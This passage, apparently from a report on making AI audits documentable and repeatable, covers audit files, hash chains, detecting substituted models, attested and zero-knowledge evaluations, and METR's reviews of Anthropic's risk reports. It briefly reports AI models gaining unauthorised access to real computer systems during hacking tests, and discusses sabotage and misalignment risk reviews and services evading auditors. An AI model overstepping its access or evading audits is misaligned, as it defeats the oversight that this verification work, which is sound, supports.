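| Departures from a required procedure, and the reason | A change to the plan after the first scores came in |

Auditors don't have to copy every item they test. In one of IAASA's examples, they select every 125th shipping report from April to September, starting with number 12345. Anyone with the shipping log can draw the same sample from that description. For a random sample of CVs, the auditors would need to keep the full list of applications, the sampling script and the seed.

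AI auditors need to go further than the financial rule in two respects. First, their audit file has to contain the model's answers and everything needed to run the test again, whereas the financial rule requires only that the reader be able to understand the work. A financial auditor who wants to repeat a check on invoice 4471 can usually ask for the invoice, but a language model may never give the same answer again, and its supplier may have withdrawn it.

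Second, financial auditors may leave superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking out of their records. In an AI audit, an abandoned version of a test, such as a prompt that the auditors tried and then reworded, can be important evidence. It is safer to keep every run that produced a result, even if the auditors later replaced the test.

It is also less clear who the experienced reader would be. An AI audit may combine machine learning, employment law and recruitment, and hardly anyone knows all three well. A team could ask one outsider from each field to read the entries in that field, preferably while the team is still together to answer questions.

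### The log in Z-Inspection

Z-Inspection, the process in which experts from several disciplines assess a system together, includes a log that tracks events as they happen. Vetter and colleagues show the log in a flow chart adapted from *Z-Inspection®* (Zicari, Brodersen and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced the process. The log runs alongside the set-up, assess and resolve phases and covers the teams, their actions, data preparation, tests and decisions.

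The first entries could record what the team learned during set-up. Zicari, who leads the initiative, also wants the team to establish the purpose of the assessment and its reasons for leaving out any stakeholders. Later entries can draw on the rapporteur's minutes. When two experts disagree and both have good arguments, Vetter and colleagues advise the team to set out both views.

These records are meant for later teams to use. In each round of an assessment, auditors document what is known and unknown about the system, as a baseline for the next round. A retired system's logs can also help the people who build or introduce its replacement.

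A log is in chronological order, so readers can easily check whether the auditors set a threshold before or after they saw the results. It is much less convenient for checking a finding, because the evidence may be scattered over six months of entries. The PCAOB wants documentation organised to link clearly to the significant findings. An AI audit needs both a log and a set of entries arranged by finding, with cross-references between them. The published log for the diabetes tool mainly lists meetings, which helps a reader follow the process but gives far too little detail to repeat any of the work.

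### What goes into the file

The file should begin with a summary that refers the reader to everything else. The PCAOB requires a "completion document" that identifies every significant finding or issue and either explains it or cites the papers that do. The international standard makes a summary optional but suggests it for large and complex audits. In an AI audit, the rest of the file could contain the plan and its changes, the log, an index of the evidence, the test specifications and transcripts, and one entry for each finding.

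The entries need to refer to one another when one specialist's finding affects another's work. Lam and colleagues describe an auditor who reads a company's risk assessment and learns that candidates on the first page of a hiring tool's results are much more likely to get an interview. The auditor who calculates the impact ratios needs to know this, because a ratio that ignores the candidates' order may miss most of the bias.

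If several firms or offices share a financial audit, the PCAOB requires the one that issues the report to first obtain certain papers from the others, including any significant information that contradicts the final conclusions. The lead auditor of an AI system would benefit from the same rule. If the engineers send only their conclusions, the lead auditor can't know whether one of their tests contradicted those conclusions.

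Here is an entry for an invented finding, from the test of career breaks that the auditors added to their plan:

| Item | Entry for finding 7 |
|---|---|
| Criterion | Replacing two years of work with a break may lower the share of CVs forwarded by at most 3 percentage points. Added to the plan on 2 April, before sampling |
| Vendor's claim | "The tool does not penalise career breaks." Lead engineer, 4 March |
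| Evidence | 7-01: list of 1,000 applications and sampling seed. 7-02: script that edits the CVs. 7-03: all 2,000 scores, with a checksum |
| Test version | Break test 1.1; frozen copy of CV tool 2.1, on the language model of 14 January; cut-off of 60; one run on 9 April by auditor A |
| Result | Forwarded without a break: 400 (40.0%). With a break: 310 (31.0%). Gap: 9.0 points; 95% interval 6.7 to 11.3 |
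| Contrary evidence | The vendor's own test found a gap of 1 point, but it used breaks of six months |
| Reviewer | Auditor B, 14 April: recalculated the result and read 20 pairs of CVs; did not rerun the tool |
| Dissent | Auditor C: the edited CVs also show two years' less experience, so 9.0 overstates the effect of the break |
| Conclusion | Criterion not met. Report C's figure beside the main one |

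A *checksum* is a short code calculated from a file's contents. If anyone alters a score, the code will almost certainly change.

The auditors investigated the dissent by making a third copy of each CV, with two years' less experience but no break, as if the applicant had started work later. The tool forwarded 388 of these copies. It forwarded the copies with a break less often, by 7.8 points (95% interval 5.6 to 10.0). Auditor C wanted 7.8 to be the main figure. The lead auditor kept 9.0 because the criterion, written before the test, compares a break with two years of work. The tool fails the criterion with either figure.

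The PCAOB expects a team member who disagrees with a final conclusion to document the disagreement, and it expects the file to include the team's basis for resolving it. An entry containing only "C objected; discussed and resolved" would not help a second team decide which comparison to repeat.

### A second auditor repeats the work

Suppose a second auditor, who knows about AI testing and recruitment but has never heard of this audit, starts from the report's statement that the tool puts applicants with career breaks at a disadvantage. The summary cites finding 7 and its three evidence files.

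The second auditor confirms that the checksum matches the scores, then counts the scores above 60. Of these, 400 belong to CVs without a break and 310 to CVs with one. In 118 pairs the tool forwarded only the CV without a break, and in 28 only the CV with one. The standard error is √(118 + 28 − 90²/1,000)/1,000, or about 1.17 points, which gives the same interval as in the entry. This check takes a few minutes and shows that the original auditors calculated correctly from the scores they had.

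Next, the second auditor draws the sample again from the employer's list, using the same script and seed, and gets the same 1,000 application numbers. This shows that nobody swapped in applications that gave a more dramatic result.

The third step is to recreate the edited CVs. The auditors deleted their own copies because they contained personal data, but the employer still has the originals and the editing script is in the file. The second auditor runs the script and finds that it left 40 CVs unchanged because the applicants had written dates such as "spring 2019", which the script could not read. So in those 40 pairs, the tool had scored the same CV twice. It had forwarded both copies of 16 CVs and neither copy of the other 24.

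Without these pairs, the tool forwarded 384 of the 960 CVs that showed no break and 294 of the 960 that showed one, so the gap rises from 9.0 to 9.4 points. The same fault affected the third copies, so auditor C's figure also rises, from 7.8 to 8.1. The conclusion stands, but the published figures need correcting. Auditor B missed the fault because the 20 pairs in the review included none of the 40 faulty ones. A review of that size had about a 44% chance of missing them all, which is why the extent of a review matters as much as the reviewer's name.

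Finally, the second auditor submits 50 of the corrected pairs to the frozen copy of the tool. If the scores differ by no more than they do between back-to-back runs, there is little reason to suspect the version or the settings. A full reproduction would require all 960 pairs.

Now suppose that the editing script is missing and the entry records only that the auditors "added a two-year break". The second auditor can still recalculate the 9.0 but has to write a new script to go any further. The new script moves the applicant's earlier jobs back by two years, so the CV shows a break without any loss of experience, and the gap comes out at 5.5 points. The second auditor can't tell whether this differs from 9.0 because of the new editing method, a mistake in the first test or a change in the tool, and will probably never learn about the 40 unchanged CVs. The intended reproduction has become a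 replication, which supports the conclusion that the tool marks down career breaks but can't confirm the first team's figure.

### The auditee's documents, the audit file and the report

Much of the evidence in an audit file comes from documents that the auditee wrote for other purposes. Datasheets, which Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed in 2018, should explain why and how the data was collected. Model cards, which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed a year later, should include the model's known limitations. Both are useful to auditors, but they aren't independent evidence because the auditee wrote them.

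The EU AI Act's *technical file* is more demanding. The provider of a high-risk system has to prepare it before putting the system on the market and keep it up to date. Annex IV requires, among other things, a description of the system and how the provider developed it, the performance measures and why they are suitable, the risk management system, changes over the system's lifetime, and the plan for monitoring it in use. The provider must keep the file available to the authorities for ten years but doesn't have to publish it. For CV-screening tools, this duty and the duty to keep logs both start in December 2027.

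Auditors can easily count the same statement twice when they use these documents. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is a catalogue for assessing AI systems in six areas, including fairness, reliability and data protection. It covered points 1, 2, 3 and 5 and part of point 8 of Annex IV in the draft Act, so a company could reuse many of its answers to the catalogue in its technical file. (The final Act numbers some of the points differently.) If the auditors then cited the technical file as confirmation of those answers, the confirmation would come from the same source as the answers.

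The documents differ in what they can support:

| Document | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Where the data came from and whom it covers, once the auditors have checked a sample | That a model trained on the data treats people fairly |
| Model card | What the developer intended and reported for one version | How a later version, or a product built on the model, behaves |
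| Technical file | That the provider documented its design, risks and tests | That the tests were good enough, or that staff follow the procedures |
| Audit file | How the auditors reached each conclusion, and whether someone else can repeat the steps | How the system behaves today, or anything the auditors did not examine |
| Public report | What the auditors concluded, within what limits | Re-performance, unless the auditors also release the evidence |

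An audit file can't replace the auditee's own records, as IAASA says of company accounts. If the vendor keeps no log of overruled scores, the auditors' notes from watching three recruiters for an afternoon are no substitute for one.

Lam and colleagues want the public report to give at least the results and the auditor's formal opinion. They would normally also include what the audit covered and left out, a description of the algorithm, the responsibilities of both sides, a statement on independence, the level of assurance and a summary of the work. They report that most AI audits publish neither their outcomes nor their procedures, often because the client insisted on confidentiality. Even when a report is complete, readers usually have to trust that the file behind it exists. Some reports omit details for security reasons, which makes the file more important.

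### Reporting templates

Two templates from 2025 try to make public reports more informative. Staufer, Yang and colleagues, in *Audit Cards*, concentrate on the circumstances of an evaluation, which can affect how much its results mean. They propose six headings. For the CV audit, the card might begin like this:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Auditor identity | Three auditors, with expertise in statistics, recruitment and employment law; the employer paid |
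| Evaluation scope | CV tool 2.1 for branch-manager jobs; not the recruiters' later decisions |
| Methodology | Paired CVs that differ in the name or in a career break; see the test specifications |
| Resource access | Scores only, plus a frozen copy of the tool for eight weeks |
| Process integrity | The vendor saw the draft findings and corrected two facts; it could not veto publication |
| Review mechanisms | One internal reviewer; an outside auditor may inspect the file |

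Staufer and colleagues also checked existing evaluation reports against these headings. Reporting varied widely, and most reports left out important context such as the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest, and how much access they had to the model. Most of the regulations and frameworks they examined gave little guidance on rigorous reporting, so an evaluator could comply with them and still omit this context.

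The other template, STREAM, is narrower. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues wrote it for the reports that developers publish about their own models, starting with tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. The template includes examples of good answers and a three-page form, which asks for details such as how a test relates to the threat, how the evaluators got the model to perform at its best, and what human performance they compared it with. A model's score of 60% is hard to interpret without knowing, for example, that experts scored 40%.

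The two templates complement each other. STREAM would show that a developer had given its model only one attempt at each question, and an audit card would show that the evaluators worked for the developer. Neither contains enough to repeat the work, which requires the prompts, transcripts and software.

Scoring reports by the share of a template they fill in reveals omissions with little effort, but the items are not equally important. A report on the CV tool that completes 19 of 20 items and omits the model version is less useful to a second team than one that omits five items about the auditors' careers. "No conflicts of interest" also counts as a completed item whether or not anyone checked. A better measurement would combine the count with an attempt to trace one or two findings back to their evidence.

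### Versions, retention and corrections

People forget details over time, and IAASA warns that documentation written after the work is likely to be less accurate than documentation written at the time. A file that auditors can quietly rewrite is also weak evidence. Financial auditors have a deadline for completing the file, which in Ireland is 60 days after the report. In the US, the PCAOB has cut the limit from 45 days to 14, according to a notice from the SEC, the financial markets regulator.

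After the file is complete, auditors may add to it but may not delete anything until the retention period ends. The PCAOB's rules require each addition to carry its date, its author's name and the reason for it. These rules guard against auditors improperly altering their files. *Select Auditing Considerations for the 2016 Audit Cycle* (2016), from CAQ, a body representing US public company auditors, drew attention to a PCAOB alert about such alterations in connection with an inspection or investigation.

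AI auditors can meet most of these requirements with *version control*, the software that programmers use to save every version of a file with its date and author. They should use it for test scripts, prompts and findings, and store a copy where the team can't rewrite the history. If they use a language model to sort transcripts or draft entries, they need to record that work too. *Building a Safe and Transparent Workflow*, a technical report on using language models in clinical research, has a suitable checklist. The checklist includes keeping timestamped prompts, retrieved material and outputs, having two people check critical claims, and maintaining a list of known errors and corrections.

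Financial auditors ordinarily keep their files for at least five years under the international standard and for seven under the PCAOB's. An AI audit file kept that long will often outlast the system it describes. If the vendor withdraws version 2.1 after a year, a second team can trace and recalculate the findings for another four or six years but can no longer reproduce them. Data protection law may also require the auditors to delete the CVs long before then. They can keep the application numbers, scores and scripts where the law allows, and note in the file the date after which nobody will be able to repeat each test.

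In the invented case, the 40 unchanged CVs are found after the report is published. The auditors should leave the original entry as it is and add a dated correction explaining the fault, who found it, the new figures of 9.4 and 8.1 points, and why the conclusion is unchanged. They should then reissue the report with a note on what they corrected. If they simply replaced 9.0 with 9.4, readers of both versions might think the tool had got worse.

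When nobody can tell whether the auditors did the work at all, the PCAOB requires persuasive evidence, other than the auditor's word, that they did enough. For a technical test, this could be the transcripts or the supplier's record of the requests. If neither exists, the auditors would do best to withdraw the finding or to rerun the test and record the actual date of the rerun.

### Paperwork and scrutiny

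All this takes time that the auditors could have spent looking for faults. In a three-week audit, four days of writing up might leave them no time for the test of career breaks. Documentation can also become the goal. An inspector can see at once that a form is incomplete but may need a week to discover that a test was badly designed, so auditors have good reason to perfect the forms. The cases of altered files suggest that some auditors cared more about how the file looked to an inspector than about whether it was true. Lam and colleagues cite the sociologist Michael Power's idea of a "regress of mistrust", in which people stop trusting the organisation, then stop trusting its auditors, and then ask for audits of the auditors.

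The financial standards allow for part of this objection. IAASA considers it neither necessary nor practicable to document every matter and judgement, and doesn't want a separate checklist for things the file already shows. The PCAOB bases the amount of detail on factors such as the risk of error, the importance of the evidence and how much judgement the work required. The record of the CV audit should therefore spend about a page explaining the choice of what to compare with a career break, but it can cover the removal of duplicate applications in a line.

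The test harness can also do most of the recording by automatically saving the version, settings, inputs, scores and times. The auditors then have to write down only their reasons, the contrary evidence and any disagreement, which are the parts of the record most likely to improve the audit. For example, Auditor C's objection led to an extra comparison. The team might have run it anyway, but having to answer the objection in writing made it much harder to ignore.

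Good records can't fix a bad test, and a thick file may give it more credibility than it deserves. The best safeguard is to judge files by using them. Someone outside the team could pick two findings at random, one of them technical, and try to repeat the work within a day or two. Auditors who expected this would have less reason to polish unnecessary forms and more reason to keep the editing script.

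## Checking an audit whose evidence is confidential

An outsider needs the applicants' CVs to repeat the test of career breaks, but the employer can't give them to strangers. The vendor is also unlikely to publish its language model's weights, because competitors could copy them and criminals could run the model without its safeguards. The auditors keep their test questions secret because a developer who sees them can train a model on them. Readers of the public report therefore can't recalculate the figure of 9.0 points.

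Auditors can show the evidence to a few people, or they can prove something about it to everyone without showing it:

| Method | What it can establish | What outsiders still take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Second auditor with the same access | Another team gets the same result from the same evidence | The independence of both teams, and that the auditee hid nothing from them |
| Supervised re-performance at the auditee's office | The chosen steps give the recorded results | That the office computer runs the real system |
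| List of redactions | What kind of evidence is missing, and which conclusions need it | The missing evidence |
| Published hash (a code calculated from a file) | Nobody has changed the file since | That the file was true and complete |
| Statistical test of a service | Its answers probably do, or don't, come from the stated model | That the service treats auditors like other customers |
| Secure hardware | A known program scored a known model on a known test | The maker of the chip |
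| Zero-knowledge proof | A model with secret weights produced a given answer or score | That the proof software is correct |

None of these methods shows that the test was suitable. For example, a chip or a proof can confirm the score of a name test even if the test misses career breaks.

### Letting one more person see the evidence

The simplest method is for a second auditor to sign the same confidentiality agreement, receive the full audit file and publish only which findings held. This works for any evidence, including interviews. But the auditee has to agree, and each extra reader could leak something. If both auditors hope for more work from the auditee, the second may also be as reluctant as the first to contradict it.

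If the evidence may not leave the building, the second auditor can examine it there. In the CV case, the employer could provide one of its own computers, have an employee watch, and let the auditor take away only the totals. The auditor should bring a copy of the original script and choose which pairs to check after arriving, so that nobody can prepare them in advance. If someone had altered the records of 50 of the 1,000 pairs, a random sample of 60 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one.

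When neither arrangement is possible, the auditors can at least list what they left out. For each gap, they should give the kind of evidence, who asked for its removal and why, and which conclusions depend on it. An entry such as "vendor removed its error rates; finding 7 depends on them" gives readers more information than an unexplained redaction.

### Sealed tests and hash chains

The checksum in finding 7 is a *hash*. The widely used hash function SHA-256 gives every file a 64-character code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code.

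Before starting a test, auditors can publish the hash of a file containing the questions, answers and scoring rules. A second auditor who later receives the file in confidence can check it against the hash to confirm that the first team hasn't changed it since. The file should include a long random string, because otherwise someone could guess the contents of a short file and hash each guess until one matched.

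A developer can read the questions in a sealed test once the auditors send them to its service. The auditors can hold back half of the questions for the second team, which makes each team's result less precise. If each team has 200 questions and scores are near 80%, chance alone could put the two results almost 8 points apart.

An audit log grows over time, so auditors can link its entries in a *hash chain*, h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i), where H is the hash function. Each hash depends on the new entry and the previous hash, and therefore on every earlier entry. A toy hash function, simple enough to check by hand, multiplies the previous hash by 37, adds 91 times the number in the entry, and keeps the last three digits. The example chain starts from h(0) = 100.

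| Entry | Original log | Log with entry 1 changed to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Largest permitted gap: 3 points | 3,700 + 273 = 3,973, so h(1) = 973 | 3,700 + 910 = 4,610, so h(1) = 610 |
| 2. CVs forwarded without a break: 400 | 36,001 + 36,400 = 72,401, so h(2) = 401 | 22,570 + 36,400 = 58,970, so h(2) = 970 |
| 3. CVs forwarded with a break: 310 | 14,837 + 28,210 = 43,047, so h(3) = 047 | 35,890 + 28,210 = 64,100, so h(3) = 100 |

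Suppose the auditors give the employer the last hash, 047, on the day they make the third entry. If someone later raises the limit to 10 points so that the tool passes, the chain will end in 100, and the employer will know that the log has changed. A forger could restore the 047 under the toy function by also changing the third entry to 727, but finding such an entry under SHA-256 would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts. The auditors must give the hash to someone else because anyone who holds the only copy of it can rewrite the log and recalculate the whole chain.

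A hash chain also can't show that records were left out. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. The company noticed the omission only in August, while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A hash chain over the original 141,000 transcripts would have passed every check. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

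### Detecting a substituted model

An audit of one model is of little use to customers whose requests go to another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might, deliberately or not, serve something other than the model it advertises. The substitute could be a smaller model from the same family (8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, for example), a copy with less precise weights, a variant with extra training, or a model from another family. The auditor sees only the answers and has to detect substitutions without accusing honest providers.

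A model can answer the same question differently each time, so auditors compare how often each answer appears. Suppose the real model answers a certain question with "yes" 70% of the time and the substitute 40% of the time. If the auditors ask it 100 times and conclude that the model is the substitute when fewer than 55% of the answers are "yes", they will be wrong only about once in a thousand audits. A provider that diverts only a tenth of its requests to the substitute is much harder to catch, because the share of "yes" answers falls only from 70% to 67%. The auditors then need nearly 1,900 queries for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

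*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests a method for both situations on 16 models from 10 families. A relay passes customers' requests to model suppliers. The method builds a reference fingerprint of each model's answers, checks whether a relay's answers match it, and estimates what share of requests the relay diverts.

*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) covers another problem, which is that a provider may run the right model but give it less time to reason than the customer paid for. Its references include work on fingerprint spoofing, where a service imitates the model it claims to run. A provider that recognises auditors' queries could also send only those to the real model. A statistical test is therefore better at catching careless providers than those determined to cheat.

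### Running the test in secure hardware

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running safety tests in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The developer doesn't have to show the auditors its weights, and the auditors don't have to show the developer their questions. Such a test could work like this:

1. The developer and the auditors agree on a test program, inspect its code and calculate its hash.
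2. The processor loads the program into the protected area and calculates the hash again.
3. The processor signs this hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The signed statement is called an *attestation*. Both sides check that the signature is genuine and that the hash matches the program they inspected.
4. The developer sends the weights and the auditors send the questions, encrypted so that only this program can read them.
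5. The program hashes the weights and the questions, runs the model and scores its answers.
6. The program releases the score and the two hashes, with a signature that readers can trace back to the chip.

A reader can compare the hash of the questions with the one the auditors published when they sealed the test, and the hash of the weights with one the developer has published for its product. Matching hashes still don't show that customers get those weights. To show that, the developer would also have to run its public service in secure hardware and let customers check the attestation.

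*Attestable Audits* acknowledges that the method depends on the hardware's makers, and cites BadRAM, an attack on such hardware that makes two memory addresses point to the same location. Mistakes in the test program are a more ordinary danger. The script that couldn't read "spring 2019" would have left the same 40 CVs unchanged even inside a protected processor. And unless the program counts its runs, a developer could test 20 versions of a model and show only the best score.

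### Proving a score without revealing the weights

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else (*A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning*, 2025). It relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip.

Suppose the CV tool had only two weights and calculated a score as w₁ × years of experience + w₂ × number of required skills. The vendor says that a CV with four years and three skills scores 29. Its secret weights are 5 and 3, and 5 × 4 + 3 × 3 = 29. The vendor could prove that it knows weights for which 4w₁ + 3w₂ − 29 = 0.

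Proving only that some weights give 29 would show very little, because weights of 2 and 7 also give 29, and the vendor could pick whichever weights suit it. The vendor therefore first publishes a *commitment*, such as a hash of the weights combined with a random string. It then has to prove that the committed weights give 29.

For a full test, the procedure is the same on a much larger scale:

1. The developer publishes a commitment to the model's weights.
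2. Programmers turn the test into a *circuit*, a long list of arithmetic operations. Its public inputs are the questions, the expected answers, the claimed score and the commitment, and its secret input is the weights. It gives zero only if the claim is true.
3. A setup program uses the circuit to generate a proving key and a verification key.
4. The developer feeds the proving key, the public inputs and the weights into a program that produces the proof.
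5. Anyone with the verification key, the public inputs and the proof can run a check that either accepts or rejects the claim.

The check can be much faster than the original calculation. In many systems, the prover encodes the intermediate results so that a single error spoils a large share of the encoded values. The verifier then inspects a few of these values at random. If an error spoils half of the values, the chance that 100 random checks all miss it is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰.

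*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used zero-knowledge proofs to show that models reached a stated accuracy or fairness on a set of inputs, without revealing the models' weights. The inputs were public, so this approach does not keep test questions confidential.

By November 2026 the technique worked on a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular reply came from the model to which the provider had committed. Auditors could ask for a proof with each answer and do the scoring themselves. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports its performance on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which uses about 17 billion of its parameters for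 each token. The right-hand column below applies those figures to a test of 400 questions, assuming 1,024 tokens for each question and its answer:

| Reported figure | For 400 questions |
|---|---|
| Preparation of the model: 39 minutes, enough for about 16 million requests | 39 minutes, once |
| Proving speed: 110 tokens per second on one H100 graphics processor | About 62 minutes |
| Proof size: 18.78 MB per request | About 7.5 GB |
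| Checking time: 17 seconds per request on 24 processor threads | Nearly 2 hours |

Per graphics processor, proving took about 72 times as much computing as ordinary use of the same model, and 94 times at the heaviest load. An auditor could manage this, but a supplier could hardly do it for every customer. Tests of agents would also take a long time to prove. The 400 attempts at Cybench's hacking exercises could have produced a billion tokens, which would take one processor about 105 days to prove, even if the speed held up in such long runs.

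FlashProve has a formal, computer-checked proof that its protocol is sound. There is no guarantee that the paper, the formal protocol and the running code describe exactly the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand. The proofs that FlashProve produces also cover only the model. If the program that extracts text from a CV drops the second page, FlashProve can prove that the model gave the remaining page a score of 58, but the applicant has still been treated unfairly.

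### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some evidence comes from interviews and internal forecasts rather than calculations. An estimate of how fast a company's research is speeding up depends partly on such evidence, and outsiders need someone they trust to read it for them. METR did this at Anthropic in 2026.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its report both with and without redactions. A reviewer who has both versions can judge whether the redactions mislead readers.

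In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026), again with redactions. METR responded with three documents that autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the argument that the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered AI that speeds up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measured that speed-up separately.

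| | Misalignment review, 20 October | Automated R&D review, 5 November | Acceleration assessment, 5 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | The internal risk report only | The private risk report and extensive other internal data | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews over eleven weeks |
| Anthropic's rights | Veto publication or redact any part | Redact non-public information | Redact non-public information |
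| Evidence withheld from METR's text | None | Any important redactions are described in the text | Most of what METR found most informative |

Access grew considerably between the first review and the other two. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR and explained that the company couldn't publish some information because criminals could use it or because it was commercially sensitive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that METR's staff received workspace and company equipment.

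Jurkovic and colleagues call their misalignment review relatively lightweight. After Anthropic commented, METR made minor changes to the review but did not change its conclusions. In the automated R&D review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

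The public risk report was more definite than the private one about how much AI was speeding up research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version described AI as speeding up the company's work, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a true figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's main indicators. The public wording was defensible, but "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

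Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the acceleration assessment. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR settled on about 2 but wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

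Readers can use these figures to see how much the estimate depends on METR's choices. METR's table of redactions lists what is missing, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Midway through the audit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR added that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, which is a good reason for readers to want a second opinion.

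A reader can't repeat the central calculation or judge the interviews. Even proof that METR calculated correctly wouldn't be enough to confirm its conclusions, because METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another evaluator with the same access might interpret it differently.

On 27 November, the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade wrote to Anthropic about the report. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not supply the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The same day, Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, asked for a confidential copy by 11 December,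 arguing that a reason for not publishing information does not justify withholding it from a parliamentary committee.

That argument seems right, since an AI developer gains nothing from a document that only the committee reads, provided nobody leaks it. With the full report, the committee could trace METR's conclusions to the evidence it cites. To check whether someone else would reach the same conclusions, the committee would need a second evaluator with access to Anthropic's data and staff.

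## How far audits in practice can be repeated

If a second evaluator disagreed with METR about Anthropic, readers would need to know how often two competent teams normally agree to interpret the disagreement. Hardly anyone has measured this for AI audits, although the method is simple. The audits that companies have had to publish in New York and the European Union give some idea of where auditors differ.

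### Measuring agreement

Suppose two teams audit the same company against 50 controls, which are specific safeguards such as retesting a model after every update. Each team marks every control as a pass or a fail without seeing the other's answers:

| | Team B: pass | Team B: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A: pass | 30 | 5 | 35 |
| Team A: fail | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 35 | 15 | 50 |

The teams agree on 40 of the 50 controls, so their raw agreement is 0.80. Some of that would happen by luck. Each team passes 70% of the controls, and if both handed out their passes at random, they would both pass a control 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both fail it 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. Chance alone would therefore give an agreement of 0.58. *Cohen's kappa*, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, is the share of the remaining agreement that the teams achieved:

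kappa = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a widely used scale from 1977, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate", but the labels are arbitrary. The estimate is also imprecise because there are only 50 controls. Its standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20/50)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.13, so the 95% interval is roughly 0.26 to 0.79.

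Kappa depends on how common failures are. Suppose that at a better-run company both teams pass the same 40 controls and again disagree on the other ten, with each team failing five of them. Raw agreement is still 0.80, but each team now passes 90% of the controls, so chance alone would give agreement of 0.82, and kappa falls to −0.11. This is a useful warning in an audit, because the two teams found no failures in common. Some statisticians consider it a defect of kappa that a handful of failures can change it so much.

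Publishing the whole table is therefore best. If Team A had passed all ten disputed controls and Team B had failed them all, kappa would be 0.55, almost the same as before, but the table would show that Team B was consistently stricter. Two teams can often fix that by agreeing on the wording of the criteria, whereas disagreements in both directions are harder to explain.

Kappa suits pass-or-fail judgements. For ordered grades, a weighted version treats a small disagreement as less serious than a large one. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, can handle more than two teams and missing answers. For a measurement such as the CV tool's gap of 3.5 points, auditors should instead check whether the two results agree within their stated errors.

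If both teams receive the same file of evidence, kappa measures how consistently they judge it. If each team collects its own, kappa also reflects whom they interviewed and which records they asked for, and it will probably be lower. Researchers should report whether the teams shared evidence or collected their own.

### Few systems have had two audits

Few published studies have had several independent teams audit the same AI system. An audit is expensive, the auditee has to grant access twice, and neither the auditee nor the first auditor gains much if the second audit contradicts the first. In November 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore jointly tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but they were working out how to test together and did not measure how often separate audits agree.

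A study of football referees suggests how much results could vary when different auditors analyse the same data. Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams of researchers the same data and asked whether players with dark skin receive more red cards than players with light skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The estimates ranged from slightly lower odds of a red card for players with dark skin (an odds ratio of 0.89) to almost three times the odds (2.93). Most teams made defensible choices about which other factors to adjust for, such as a player's position.

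Auditors of a hiring tool face much the same question and choices, although this wasn't an AI audit. The teams could also choose their own methods, so a shared procedure would probably have brought their estimates closer together.

### COMPAS: the same data and opposite conclusions

Even with the same data and the same calculations, two teams can disagree about whether a system is fair. The best-known example is COMPAS, the American tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and looked up who had been charged with a new crime within two years. It published its data and code, so anyone could recalculate these figures:

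| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, scored medium or high | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, scored low | 532 | 461 |
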